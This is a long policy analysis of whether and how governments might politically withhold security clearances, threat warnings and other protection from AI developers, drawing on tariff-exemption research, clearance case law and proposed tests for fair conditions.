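Before Trump, Dwight Eisenhower's government also withdrew a critic's access to secrets. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission refused to restore the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The commission cited his character and his past association with communists, but the original charges had also included his opposition to a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, voided the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

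Oppenheimer had a weeks-long hearing with witnesses and lawyers, but he still lost his clearance through a process the government later disowned. The formal procedure left a record for historians to examine, but it did not protect him at the time.

In 2018 Trump announced that he was revoking the clearance of John Brennan, a former CIA director who criticised him on television. In 2021 Biden said that Trump should not receive the intelligence briefings that former presidents usually get, citing his "erratic behavior". Biden had a security argument, since Trump might have disclosed what he heard, but he was also denying a customary benefit to a political opponent. Each of these cases involved one person, and the group suspensions at the law firms and SentinelOne seem to be new. Howell wrote that no president had ever issued an order like the one against Perkins Coie.

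In November 2019 India's government, led by Narendra Modi, withdrew the Special Protection Group, the elite unit that guards the prime minister, from Sonia Gandhi and her children Rahul and Priyanka, who led the opposition Congress party. The family had received that protection after a suicide bomber killed Sonia's husband, the former prime minister Rajiv Gandhi, in 1991. The government said a threat review supported the change, and it gave the Gandhis a strong detail from another force. The party called the withdrawal a vendetta. Weeks later parliament amended the law to limit the unit's protection to serving prime ministers, former prime ministers for five years after they leave office, and family members living with them.

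The Indian government had a better defence than Trump in two respects. It replaced the protection with something nearly as good, and it then wrote a rule that will also apply to Modi. But the rule came after the decision and matched it exactly, so it does not show whether the decision was politically motivated. A government that wanted to exclude a particular AI developer could likewise choose a neutral-looking test that the developer would fail.

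### How often discretionary benefits follow politics

These cases show that officials sometimes punish critics, but famous cases are a poor guide to how often they do. Economists have looked for political bias in benefits that governments hand out by the thousand.

The most relevant study concerns tariffs. In 2018 the Trump administration began taxing Chinese imports and allowed companies to apply for exemptions product by product. The Office of the US Trade Representative decided each application alone. Its published criteria included whether the tariff would do severe harm and whether the product was available outside China. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) matched 7,015 applications from publicly traded companies with the donations that the companies' political action committees made in the 2016 election cycle, before the tariffs existed.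 The office approved 1,022 of these applications, or 14.6 per cent.

Companies were more likely to win approval if they had given more to Republicans, and less likely if they had given more to Democrats. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much donations varied between firms) in donations to Republicans raised the probability of approval by 3.94 percentage points, while the same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points. Each effect is about a quarter of the base rate of 14.6 per cent. Spending on lobbying also raised the probability, by 2.15 points.

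The negative effect matters most here. Success after lobbying does not prove favouritism, because a company that lobbies may win by explaining its problem better. It is much harder to see why donating to Democrats two years earlier would weaken a company's case for an exemption. The pattern held when the economists compared firms within the same state, left out politically important industries and allowed for the number of jobs at stake.

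Donations are not random, though, and only about a third of the companies had a political action committee, most of which gave to both parties. The economists also had data on only one administration. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they said they were still obtaining data on the smaller number of exemptions handled by the Biden administration. Until those are analysed, it is unknown whether a Democratic administration did the same in reverse.

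Applications that met the official criteria were still more likely to succeed, and a firm with a strong case could win despite having the wrong political connections. The economists estimate that without political connections, about 928 applications would have won approval instead of 1,022. The published criteria reduced political influence but did not eliminate it, probably because the office that wrote them also judged whether each product met them, without effective outside oversight.

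#### A null result

The same economists also examined exemptions from the tariffs that Trump put on steel and aluminium in 2018, and found no relationship between political donations and approval. The Commerce Department ran that process, and an inspector general monitored it. The difference between the two results is the best available hint that oversight reduces favouritism, because the president, the year and the type of benefit were the same.

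It is only a hint, because the two processes also differed in the products they covered, the officials who decided and the rules they applied. An inspector general cannot guarantee good conduct but can expose problems. In 2019 the Commerce Department's inspector general warned that unrecorded contacts between officials and companies gave the appearance of improper influence over steel exemptions.

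Before 2018, companies usually sought relief from tariffs on particular goods through bills in Congress that in practice needed unanimous consent. In *Protection for Free*, Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2013) studied such bills from 1999 to 2006. According to Fotak and colleagues' summary, a tariff suspension was less likely to pass when other firms objected, and lobbying spending had little or no effect. A single legislator could block a bill, which made it hard to use the process to punish the other party's donors but gave objecting competitors a good deal of power.

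#### Disaster aid

American presidents have more freedom over disaster declarations. A governor asks for federal help after a flood or storm, and the president decides whether to grant it. In a 2003 study of disaster payments, the economists Thomas Garrett and Russell Sobel found that states that mattered more to the president's electoral prospects got more declarations, and states with members of Congress on the committees overseeing the federal disaster agency got more money. They estimated that politics rather than need explained nearly half of all disaster relief.

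Andrew Reeves, a political scientist, reached a similar conclusion about disaster declarations in 2011. A highly competitive state could expect twice as many declarations as an uncompetitive one, and each declaration gained the president more than one percentage point of the vote in that state. The link between competitiveness and declarations began with the Stafford Act of 1988, which widened the president's power to declare disasters. This is good evidence that political bias grows when officials have more discretion. But presidents were helping states whose votes they wanted, which is different from punishing states that had criticised them.

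The disaster agency publishes a damage threshold per resident, which guides its advice to the president. The president can ignore it, and Congress has forbidden the government to deny aid to an area solely because of an arithmetic formula based on income or population. That ban protects small places with severe local damage. It also means disaster aid is not a clean test of whether a binding formula would remove the bias.

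#### Other governments

This kind of favouritism has happened before, in the United States and elsewhere. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, under a Democratic president, companies with directors connected to the Republicans gained federal contracts, while those connected to the Democrats lost them. Fotak and colleagues cite estimates of a $270 million average gain and a $77 million average loss. They also report that a new president in South Korea put people from his own networks in charge of state-owned companies, which then gave contracts on uncommercial terms to firms in the same networks.

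The economists Asim Khwaja and Atif Mian found that companies in Pakistan with a politician on the board borrowed 45 per cent more than other companies and defaulted more often. Government banks favoured these companies, but private banks did not. The result suggests that private substitutes for government security help can shield an AI developer from favouritism, to the extent that they can replace that help.

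#### What carries over to a threat warning

Tariff exemptions are in one respect more prone to political bias than security help would be. Refusing an exemption costs the government nothing and even brings in revenue, while withholding a warning may harm the country as well as the developer.

In another respect, the comparison understates how easily officials could use security help to punish a developer. An exemption from the trade office applied to every company that imported the same product, so refusing a Democratic donor also hurt its competitors, including any that had given to Republicans. A security warning can go to one company alone, so an official could withhold one from a developer without annoying anyone he wanted to please.

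The bias would also be much harder to detect. Fotak and colleagues could find it because the government published thousands of applications with each company's name and result. A researcher comparing two groups of firms would need about 1,500 decisions in each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the approval rate from 14.6 to 11.2 per cent. There are perhaps a dozen frontier AI developers, each of which may receive a handful of specific warnings a year, and no agency publishes a list of those warnings.

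## Would the courts stop politically motivated withdrawal?

Five trial judges have ruled against the Trump administration for taking security clearances away from its opponents. A developer that lost its clearances for criticising the president could hope for the same result, at least until a higher court disagrees. Its chances would be much worse if officials followed their ordinary procedures in revoking the clearances, and close to zero if an agency stopped contacting it.

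### Why judges rarely review clearances

The main obstacle to a court challenge is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy had denied a clearance to a worker at one of its facilities because of his criminal record, and he lost his job. An appeals court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could decide whether the Navy's judgement was sound. The Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that a clearance decision predicts whether someone might give away a secret, and that outsiders without experience of protecting secrets cannot judge how much risk is acceptable. It added that nobody has a right to a clearance.

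The case decided only what one board could do under one statute, as the Yale Law Journal article *Security Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights* explains. But the justices also made broader remarks about the president's power over classified information, and lower courts have built on them.

In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit extended the rule to constitutional claims. According to the opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas (2024), who also wrote the September 2026 ruling against Anthropic, the FBI revoked Jason Lee's security clearance after he failed three polygraph tests, then fired him because his job required a clearance. *National Security or Nothing to See* (Singh) reports that Lee had earlier been a confidential source exposing how the bureau used polygraphs, and that he said the FBI was punishing him for it. The court dismissed his claims without deciding whether he was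 right. It held that the Constitution leaves clearance decisions to the executive, and that judges have no workable way to measure qualities such as loyalty. Congress could let judges review these decisions, but only by saying so clearly, according to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog.

The D.C. Circuit has also applied *Egan* to background checks and to permission to work around nuclear materials, so it would probably apply the case to facility clearances. The government could go further and argue that choosing whom to brief on a classified threat is also a decision about who may see secrets.

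### Challenging the method

Challengers have got around *Egan* by contesting how officials reached a decision rather than the decision itself. In 1993 the D.C. Circuit heard federal employees' challenge to questions about drug use and mental health that the government asked clearance applicants, because it could rule on the questions without judging anyone's trustworthiness. The employees lost. In 2012 the court allowed a claim that FBI employees had discriminated by knowingly passing false information to the officials who handle clearances. A developer might use that ruling if an official negotiating a contract with it invented a concern about its security chief.

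Judge Amir Ali relied on both precedents in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, his December 2025 ruling for the whistleblowers' lawyer Mark Zaid. He considered whether the government could revoke a clearance without checking whether its holder was trustworthy, not whether Zaid was trustworthy. The agencies conceded that they had skipped their usual process. Long-standing executive orders require written reasons, a chance to respond and a chance to question hostile witnesses. Ali noted that the government had told the Supreme Court in *Egan* that the board could reject a clearance decision if the employee had not received such protections.

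The government argued that Trump's memorandum overrode the older orders. Ali answered that Trump had told agencies to act "consistent with existing law", which included those orders. He also noted that Trump had cited the "national interest" but not national security. A president could avoid both problems by drafting the next memorandum more carefully, although Zaid's constitutional claims would remain.

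The law firms made a similar argument on appeal. Their lawyer, Paul Clement, said agencies normally weigh 13 factors for each person, as Curriden (2026) reports in *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals*. One Perkins Coie lawyer had passed that review in February 2025, weeks before Trump suspended the whole firm's clearances. The government acknowledged that it suspended them without regard to anyone's job or military service, according to The Steady State.

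This approach works only against officials who skip the assessment. Suppose a developer's chief executive criticised the president, and a week later an agency worked through the 13 factors for each of the developer's cleared employees and recorded a doubt about every employee. *Lee* would probably stop a judge from asking why the doubts appeared then. Retaliation would still be slower and harder to hide inside the agency, because an official would have to write down the doubts and might refuse.

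### The government's case on appeal

On 14 May 2026, Abhishek Kambli of the Justice Department defended the law-firm orders and the Zaid memorandum before three D.C. Circuit judges. He said judges could not review a president's clearance decisions even if the president excluded people by race. Judge Cornelia Pillard asked about a Democratic president who revoked the clearance of every lawyer with a Republican client. According to Law & Crime, Kambli said that would be unreviewable too, and that the remedies were impeachment, elections and new laws. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026) reports that he also argued existing orders do not bind a president who revokes a clearance.

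Kambli complained more broadly that trial judges had disliked the orders and denied Trump the benefit of settled precedent. "President Trump is not beneath the law," he said, according to the Associated Press article *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump's sanctions against them* (2026).

The hypothetical cases made his position sound extreme, but the government's written argument is harder to dismiss. The Justice Department's *Brief for Appellants* (2026) called the difference between suspending one clearance and suspending many "a distinction without a difference". It argued that somebody has to weigh the risks either way, and that the president has more authority to do so than an agency's examiners. It also argued that if the firms had only wanted individual reviews, the trial judges could have required them. Instead, the judges restored all the clearances and, in three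 of the four cases, told the government to stop reviewing clearances under the executive orders.

That is a fair criticism of the law-firm rulings, although courts often restore the earlier position when an agency has skipped a required step. It applies less to Ali's ruling, because he left agencies free to review Zaid's clearance in the normal way.

Judge Neomi Rao, who also sat on the Anthropic panel, seemed the most sympathetic to the government. She asked whether a president could refuse clearances to supporters of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group. Clement said courts could hear such a case, but agreed that the president could make that judgement. Rao answered that, in that case, judges could not decide which groups a president may distrust. In a brief supporting Zaid, the ACLU of D.C. (2026) argued that Congress's laws on clearances show that the president's power has limits.

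Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026) reports that James Pearce, a lawyer at Washington Litigation Group, said reviving the clearance section was one of the government's best chances. The court could strike down the rest of each order and still allow the clearance suspensions. Such a ruling would help a developer whose customers the government had threatened, but not one that had lost its clearances.

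Observers expected a decision within weeks of the hearing, but the case was apparently still pending six months later. Simson reports that Clement thinks a divided decision would make an appeal to the Supreme Court more likely.

### What a developer would have to prove

A developer that overcame *Egan*, or lost something other than a clearance, would rely mainly on the First Amendment. The Supreme Court held in *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972) that the government may not deny a person a benefit because of his speech, even if he has no right to the benefit. Three later lines of cases apply that rule to different kinds of pressure.

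#### Retaliation

Ali's test for retaliation requires that the developer engaged in protected speech, that officials did something that would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that they did it because of the speech. Criticising the government is protected speech, and the penalty can be small. In a 1990 opinion that Ali cited, the Supreme Court suggested that even denying a public employee a birthday party could count if officials meant it as punishment. A deliberately vague threat briefing could therefore count too.

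Cause is much harder to prove. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a school board declined to renew the contract of a teacher who had called a radio station about a staff dress code and made obscene gestures at pupils. The Supreme Court held that the teacher had to show that his speech was a substantial or motivating reason for the decision. The board could still win by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway.

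Officials who withhold security help can usually give a nonpolitical reason, such as a shortage of specialists or the need to protect a source. The courts in the two Anthropic cases disagreed about whether the government's stated reason was the real one.

Zaid had unusually good evidence. Trump had called him a "sleazeball" and suggested suing him for treason, and Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, agreed in an interview that the revocations had been "fun". Clement told the appeals judges that most retaliation cases depend on speculation or on extensive searches of the other side's records, but that Trump had stated his motives in the orders. Getting internal records can take a long time. A federal judge did not order the White House to produce communications about the law-firm orders and deals until November 2026, 20 months after Trump signed the Perkins Coie order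 (Knezevich 2026, *White House Ordered To Provide Docs On BigLaw Deals*).

#### Threats to other companies

Officials can also hurt a developer by threatening its cloud provider or customers. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to drop it and offered one insurer leniency on unrelated violations in return. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. A court asks whether the official's words, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. It considers the tone, the official's power over the listener, how the listener took the message, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

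*Vullo* is useful against hints, because the official need not spell out the threat. It also avoids *Egan*, because a call to a cloud provider is not a clearance decision. But the developer has to find out about the call, and the provider may not want to testify against its own regulator. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a few weeks after *Vullo*, the plaintiffs said officials had pressed social media companies to suppress their posts. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because they had not shown a close enough link between that pressure and the companies' actions against them.

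#### Conditions on help

An agency might offer security help only to developers that accept certain terms. The closest precedent is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), about a law that gave money for fighting AIDS abroad only to groups with a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the condition for the American groups that had sued. It held that the government may decide what its programme pays for, but may not use the money as leverage over what a recipient says outside the programme.

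Under that test, an agency could probably require a developer to store classified warnings securely and report break-ins, but not to endorse the administration's AI policy. Whether it could require the developer to join a safety coalition is less clear. If members had to let outsiders test their models, that duty would mostly concern conduct, and a court might see it as part of a programme to protect those models. A duty to praise the coalition's principles in public would look much more like the AIDS condition.

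On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review an injunction protecting some researchers and institutions whose federal grants the administration had cancelled under two orders against diversity programmes. The Ninth Circuit had upheld that protection because the government had discriminated by viewpoint. But a panel of another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, lifted an injunction against the same orders, according to The Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026). A developer's chances might therefore depend on where it sued.

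These precedents are also easier to use for a developer that already had the benefit. When the Supreme Court protected government contractors from retaliation in 1996, it left open whether a firm seeking its first contract has the same protection. A developer that has never received a threat briefing is in much the same position.

### When help never comes

Suppose the FBI learns that a spy has joined a developer that often criticises the president, and an official decides not to warn the developer. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs for executions. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce the law. It reasoned that agencies have to ration their resources, and that when an agency does nothing there is no action for a court to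 examine. Congress can overcome the presumption by giving an agency rules to follow, but it left decisions about most of CISA's help to the director's "unreviewable" discretion.

A developer may still have a constitutional claim. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a man said the CIA had dismissed him for being gay. A statute let the CIA's director dismiss anyone he thought it advisable to dismiss, but the Supreme Court let the man's constitutional claims proceed because Congress had not clearly excluded them. A developer could make the same argument about CISA's statute, which does not mention constitutional claims. In *Lee*, however, the D.C. Circuit treated *Webster* as a case about power that Congress had given an agency, and clearances as part of the president's own constitutional power. The argument would therefore work better if the government refused to send a CISA team than if it refused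 to give a classified briefing.

The Constitution does not generally oblige the government to protect people from others. The Supreme Court set out this rule in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989). County social workers had known of signs that a father was abusing his four-year-old son but left the boy at home, and the father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. So a developer could not claim a constitutional right to be warned about a spy. But the justices said in a footnote that a state may not selectively deny its protection to disfavoured minorities. The Court did not have political critics in mind, but combined with the rule against retaliation, the footnote supports an argument that an agency may not warn other developers but leave one out because of its opinions.

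The larger difficulty is that a developer may not know a warning existed. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and campaigners feared that the government would intercept their calls with people abroad. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue because they could not show that interception was about to happen. It also held that money spent on avoiding interception did not count as an injury. A developer that only suspects an agency of withholding a warning would probably be unable to sue for the same reason.

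Even if a leak revealed the missing warning, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the Air Force refused to give its accident report to the widows of three civilians killed in a plane crash. When the report became public decades later, the families said it showed poor maintenance and contained no real secrets, but the courts would not reopen the case.

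If a developer sued, the government would often have a real reason for secrecy, because a file explaining why an agency didn't warn the developer about a spy might identify the source who exposed the spy. A judge might read the file in private, but the developer's lawyers probably couldn't, so they would have no way to challenge an official's claim that silence protected the source.

A developer that overcame these obstacles would still be unlikely to win damages. Federal law generally bars damages claims over officials' discretionary choices, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to let people sue federal officers personally for retaliating against their speech. At most, the developer could expect a court to order the government to treat it fairly in future, and that order would come after the spy had already taken the files.

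### How likely is a remedy?

This ranking is a judgement based on these cases, and runs from the most to the least likely court remedy. Clearances come first because judges have ordered the government to restore them, and no comparable ruling covers the other kinds of security help.

| Form of pressure | Chance of a useful court order | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending a whole company's clearances for a stated political reason | Good for now | Every trial judge in the law-firm and Zaid cases ruled against the government, but the appeal is pending |
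| Threatening companies that deal with the developer | Good if the threat is public, fair if private | *Vullo* applies and *Egan* does not, but the developer needs evidence of the threat |
| Writing limits on the developer's speech into an agreement about help | Fair to good | The AIDS funding case applies, and the agreement is the evidence |
| Hinting that help depends on a political favour | Fair to poor | The developer heard the hint, but officials can deny it |
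| Refusing to send an incident response team | Poor | A constitutional claim may survive, but the agency can say its teams were busy |
| Revoking a person's clearance after an ordinary review | Poor | *Lee* blocks the claim, so the main protection is the agency's own hearing |
| Delaying a clearance | Poor | Delays are common, and the government would cite *Egan* |
| Giving a late or vague briefing | Very poor | The developer cannot compare its briefing with what others received |
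| Never sending a warning | Close to none | The developer does not know that there was anything to send |

If the D.C. Circuit accepts Kambli's argument, suspended clearances would drop to near the bottom of the ranking, because judges could not consider a political motive even if the president announced it.

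## When is it fair to withhold security help or attach conditions to it?

Courts are unlikely to catch an official who quietly withholds a warning, so a lot depends on which reasons officials and developers accept as fair. An agency does nothing wrong if it keeps a secret to save a source's life, or declines to send a team back to a company that ignored its advice last time. It is hard to allow decisions like these without also giving an excuse to an official who withholds help because they dislike a chief executive's opinions.

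### The case for discretion

Suppose an official in a foreign ministry tells the CIA that his country has placed a spy with an American developer. If the developer dismisses the spy a week later, the ministry will ask who knew, and the official may go to prison. No rule can settle when the danger to him outweighs the danger to the developer, but a rule can require the agency to try a tearline, a version of the intelligence that leaves out whatever would expose the source. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, sketches how this could work against a phishing campaign, in which attackers send fraudulent messages to steal passwords. Every developer gets the tearline, searches its systems for signs of the campaign and reports back, even if it finds nothing. Developers that found signs then get more detail, regardless of their political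 connections.

A tearline, the part of an intelligence report written to be shared without revealing the source, doesn't work when only one person could have known the fact. Silence may then be the only safe choice. But the danger to the source does not depend on what the developer has said about the president, so an agency that stays silent for this reason would also keep the secret from a developer it liked.

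Agents may also fear that a warning will reach the spy. A rule can let them delay, or brief the chief executive or a board member instead of the security team, but it is little help if they suspect the chief executive. The stakes may extend beyond the company, because the administration is pushing frontier developers to work with the national laboratories that support America's nuclear deterrent. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes such work as having important national security implications. A spy at a developer might learn about the laboratories too. That gives officials a good reason to limit what they share with the developer, and a better reason to find the spy.

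Agencies also have too few people to help everyone. Former FBI director Christopher Wray said Chinese espionage was forcing the bureau to open a new counterintelligence investigation every 12 hours, or about 730 a year, according to War on the Rocks (2025). CISA's red team, which attacks a client's network to find its weak points, once spent eight months on a single federal agency. The team lost staff in early 2025, Mitch and colleagues report, and DCSA had a large backlog of clearance investigations. Rules won't add analysts, and an experienced duty officer will rank two break-ins on the same night better than any formula. But rules can list what the officer should weigh, such as the value of the model at risk and whether the company can cope alone, neither of which depends on the company's politics.

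Officials may face a threat before there is a rule for handling it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went offline within three days of going on sale in June 2026, after a private letter from the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to it. According to *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), the apparent triggers were a concern about a jailbreak and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. If the concern was justified, speed mattered. But because the letter was private, outsiders cannot check which test officials applied, or whether they would have reacted the same way to a call about a different company.

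A rule could not describe an emergency in advance, but it could let officials act in one and make them justify their actions afterwards. Most emergencies are reasons to send help quickly, so the rule could let officials give a developer more than its entitlement in a crisis but never less. Officials could still give the extra help only to their friends.

The last practical worry is that published criteria would guide spies to unprotected firms, for example if agencies announced that they helped only signatories of the White House accord. Agencies can reduce this risk by publishing the criteria but not the names of the firms that meet them. Trump's June 2026 executive order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), goes further by having the NSA's director use a classified benchmark to decide which models have strong enough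 hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for a decision on its own model. Foreign services don't learn the threshold, but nobody outside government can check that the director used the same one for every company. The worry applies mostly to narrow criteria. If every frontier developer qualified, a spy who read the rule would learn only that all of them had protection.

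#### Who should have the last word

Defenders of discretion also argue that the government should have the authority to make these decisions because voters can remove a president who misjudges a threat, but not the head of an AI company. In May 2026, the Pentagon told the D.C. Circuit that Hegseth had acted well within his legal discretion when he labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ*).

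Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company" (quoted in Gruber, 2026). According to a summary in Stratechery's *Higher Powers and Lower Macs*, Thompson accepts that Anthropic's concerns are legitimate but considers its position "intolerable". His comparison explains why a government would want leverage over a powerful AI company. It doesn't show that every use of that leverage is fair, because governments can also have incentives to act unfairly.

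Many critics of the Pentagon accept that it needs some discretion. The Foundation for American Innovation supported Anthropic in its *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), but said the department's power over supply-chain risks "deserves serious respect". It added that Congress had specified when and how the department may use that power. *Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference* (Foretek, 2026) reports that nearly 150 former judges told the same court that judges should not defer to the executive merely because it invokes national security. Under either argument, an agency could still protect a source or choose where to send a team.

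### The case for conditions

A red team that spends eight months on a company has wasted its time if the company ignores the findings. A careless company may also leak what agencies tell it, and a company that expects free protection has less reason to pay for its own. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The overseers believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards, and they used rewards as well as penalties. Developers also set conditions when they share secrets with the government. Trump's June order makes the government's early access to their models subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk.

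It is better to make security help conditional on a developer acting on the advice it gets than on the developer already having good security. Suppose, using invented figures, that the theft of a model would do the country $50 billion of damage. If a team visits a careful developer, the yearly risk of theft falls from 6 to 5 per cent, which is worth $500 million a year to the country. At a careless developer, the risk falls from 15 to 10 per cent if the developer fixes what the team finds, which is worth $2.5 billion a year, but only to 14.8 per cent if it ignores the findings, which is worth $100 million. If officials demanded good security before sending anyone, they would skip the most valuable visit.

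CSET would have the government share intelligence and expertise with AI companies without asking for safety commitments in return, because sharing serves national security as well as the companies. It also wants developers to be more open about their models, but through voluntary disclosure or legislation. Mitch and colleagues warn that security is likely to remain uneven when companies choose their own practices. But strict conditions can lead a developer to decline the help, which leaves its models without the extra protection.

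### Safety commitments unrelated to theft

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting CAISI test models for national security risks before release, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Such a test might show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but it would not make the model's weights harder to steal. Could agencies fairly refuse to protect a developer that declined the tests?

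There is a reasonable case for requiring developers to let outsiders test their models before they receive security help. The harm from a theft depends on what the stolen model can do, and agencies can't judge how much protection a model needs if nobody outside the company has tested it. If agencies also protected developers that skip the tests, public money would help the less cautious ones stay ahead.

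However, the theft of an untested model may be worse for the public than the theft of a tested one, because a foreign state would have a dangerous system whose flaws nobody had measured. Congress could also require safety tests directly. Trump's June order did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. If agencies stopped giving security warnings to developers outside its voluntary framework, joining would become close to compulsory without a vote in Congress.

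Commitments can also grow. The June order provides for "trusted partners" to get early access to powerful models, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies that officials may ask these partners for sensitive information and continued collaboration.

Objections to conditions are more convincing for warnings and for help after a break-in, because these protect the public as well as the developer. Conditions are easier to justify for expensive extras such as a long red-team assessment, since agencies have to choose which developers get them anyway.

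Officials could also reward safety commitments with something other than protection, such as relief from legal liability. In November 2026, members of the Super Intelligence Force urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months to encourage developers to report them, according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News' account of a Bloomberg report. Withdrawing this relief would increase a developer's legal risk without helping spies.

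### A test for fair conditions

A fair condition on security help would meet six requirements.

- Connection: the condition makes the help work better, or protects something the help puts at risk.
- Application to all firms: officials ask the same of every developer, including the ones they like.
- Publication in advance: a developer can read the condition before it breaks it.
- Evidence: officials have facts that someone outside the dispute could check, in secret if necessary.
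- Proportion: officials withhold only the help that the problem affects.
- A way back: officials say what would restore the help, and restore it when the developer has done it.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 comes close to applying equally to all firms. It gives businesses that share information about digital threats legal protection for defensive monitoring that might otherwise break surveillance rules, and no official decides which businesses deserve it. The CNA article *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported in November 2026 that the law was due to expire the following month.

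The most important requirement is that a condition be related to security. Making help conditional on not criticising the president would still be political even if the government published the rule, applied it to every company, checked the evidence carefully, suspended help for only a week and restored it after an apology.

### Five reasons for refusing help

Any of these reasons could fail the test if officials applied it to only one company without notice. The table assumes that they published it in advance and applied it to every company.

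| Stated reason | Connection to the help | Most that officials could fairly withhold | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak protection of model weights | Strong | Classified detail and costly services | Fix the listed faults |
| Suspected spy on staff | Strong | Details that might reach the suspect, for a limited time | The investigation clears or removes the suspect |
| Refusal to join a safety coalition | Disputed | Costly extras, and perhaps not even those | Join, if membership is open |
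| Refusal of a military use | Strong only for help that protects military work | Services for defence contractors | Take on defence work again |
| Public criticism of officials | None | Nothing | None needed |

#### Weak protection of model weights

Most people would accept withholding help from a developer because its security is weak, but they could disagree about how much security to demand. Leaked assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, at or slightly below level 3 of RAND's five levels. If agencies demanded level 4, both companies would have to reach it alone before getting the help they need to reach it. It would be fairer to demand measures a company can take by itself and an auditor can check, such as limiting who can copy the weights and recording every copy.

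In the authorisation scheme that Mitch and colleagues outline, officials grade a fault as low, moderate or high risk, and can order an immediate repair, accept a temporary fix or extend the deadline. They suspend or revoke the authorisation only if the developer fails to fix the fault. Mitch and colleagues also warn that strict requirements can keep small firms out, so a single standard could favour the richest developers. Scaling the requirements to the danger of a company's models would reduce that problem.

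#### A suspected spy on staff

A suspected spy at a developer is usually a reason to give the developer more counterintelligence support, though agents may have to hide that support from the suspect. Nationality alone is not evidence of spying. Mitch and colleagues describe a possible scheme in which developers submit the names of people seeking sensitive jobs and an agency returns a pass or a fail, but they warn that incomplete or outdated records could flag innocent people.

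Reasonable people would disagree about how long agents may wait before warning a developer about a suspected spy. Investigators may want to leave him in place to identify his contacts, while his employer keeps losing secrets. Frudd reports that prosecutors and company officials both spoke about the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of hiding a recording device at OpenAI. After that, the need to avoid alerting him could not justify silence. If an arrest did not end that justification, an official who wanted to hurt a critic could cite a secret suspicion for years, and the developer could not answer it.

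#### Refusal to join a safety coalition

If a coalition requires its members to guard their weights, that requirement is a fair condition for the costlier kinds of help. People disagree about the other membership commitments. Those who think an untested model could kill a great many people may see the loss of a few government services as mild pressure to join. Others don't trust officials to define safety, and worry that the commitments will come to include whatever the White House wants. Both worries are reasonable, and whether these conditions are fair depends partly on who writes the commitments and how easily officials can change them.

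Signing the White House accord could be a fair condition for security help only once membership is also open, with a published way to join. Shorouk News reports that Clayton raised the possibility of more companies joining.

#### Refusal of a military use

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and a soldier might reasonably ask why it should protect a company that restricts how the military uses its products. In a response to Thompson, Robert Wiblin summarises the argument that a company building AI as powerful as Anthropic expects is creating a power base that could rival the American military. On this view, such a company owes the state more than an ordinary supplier does.

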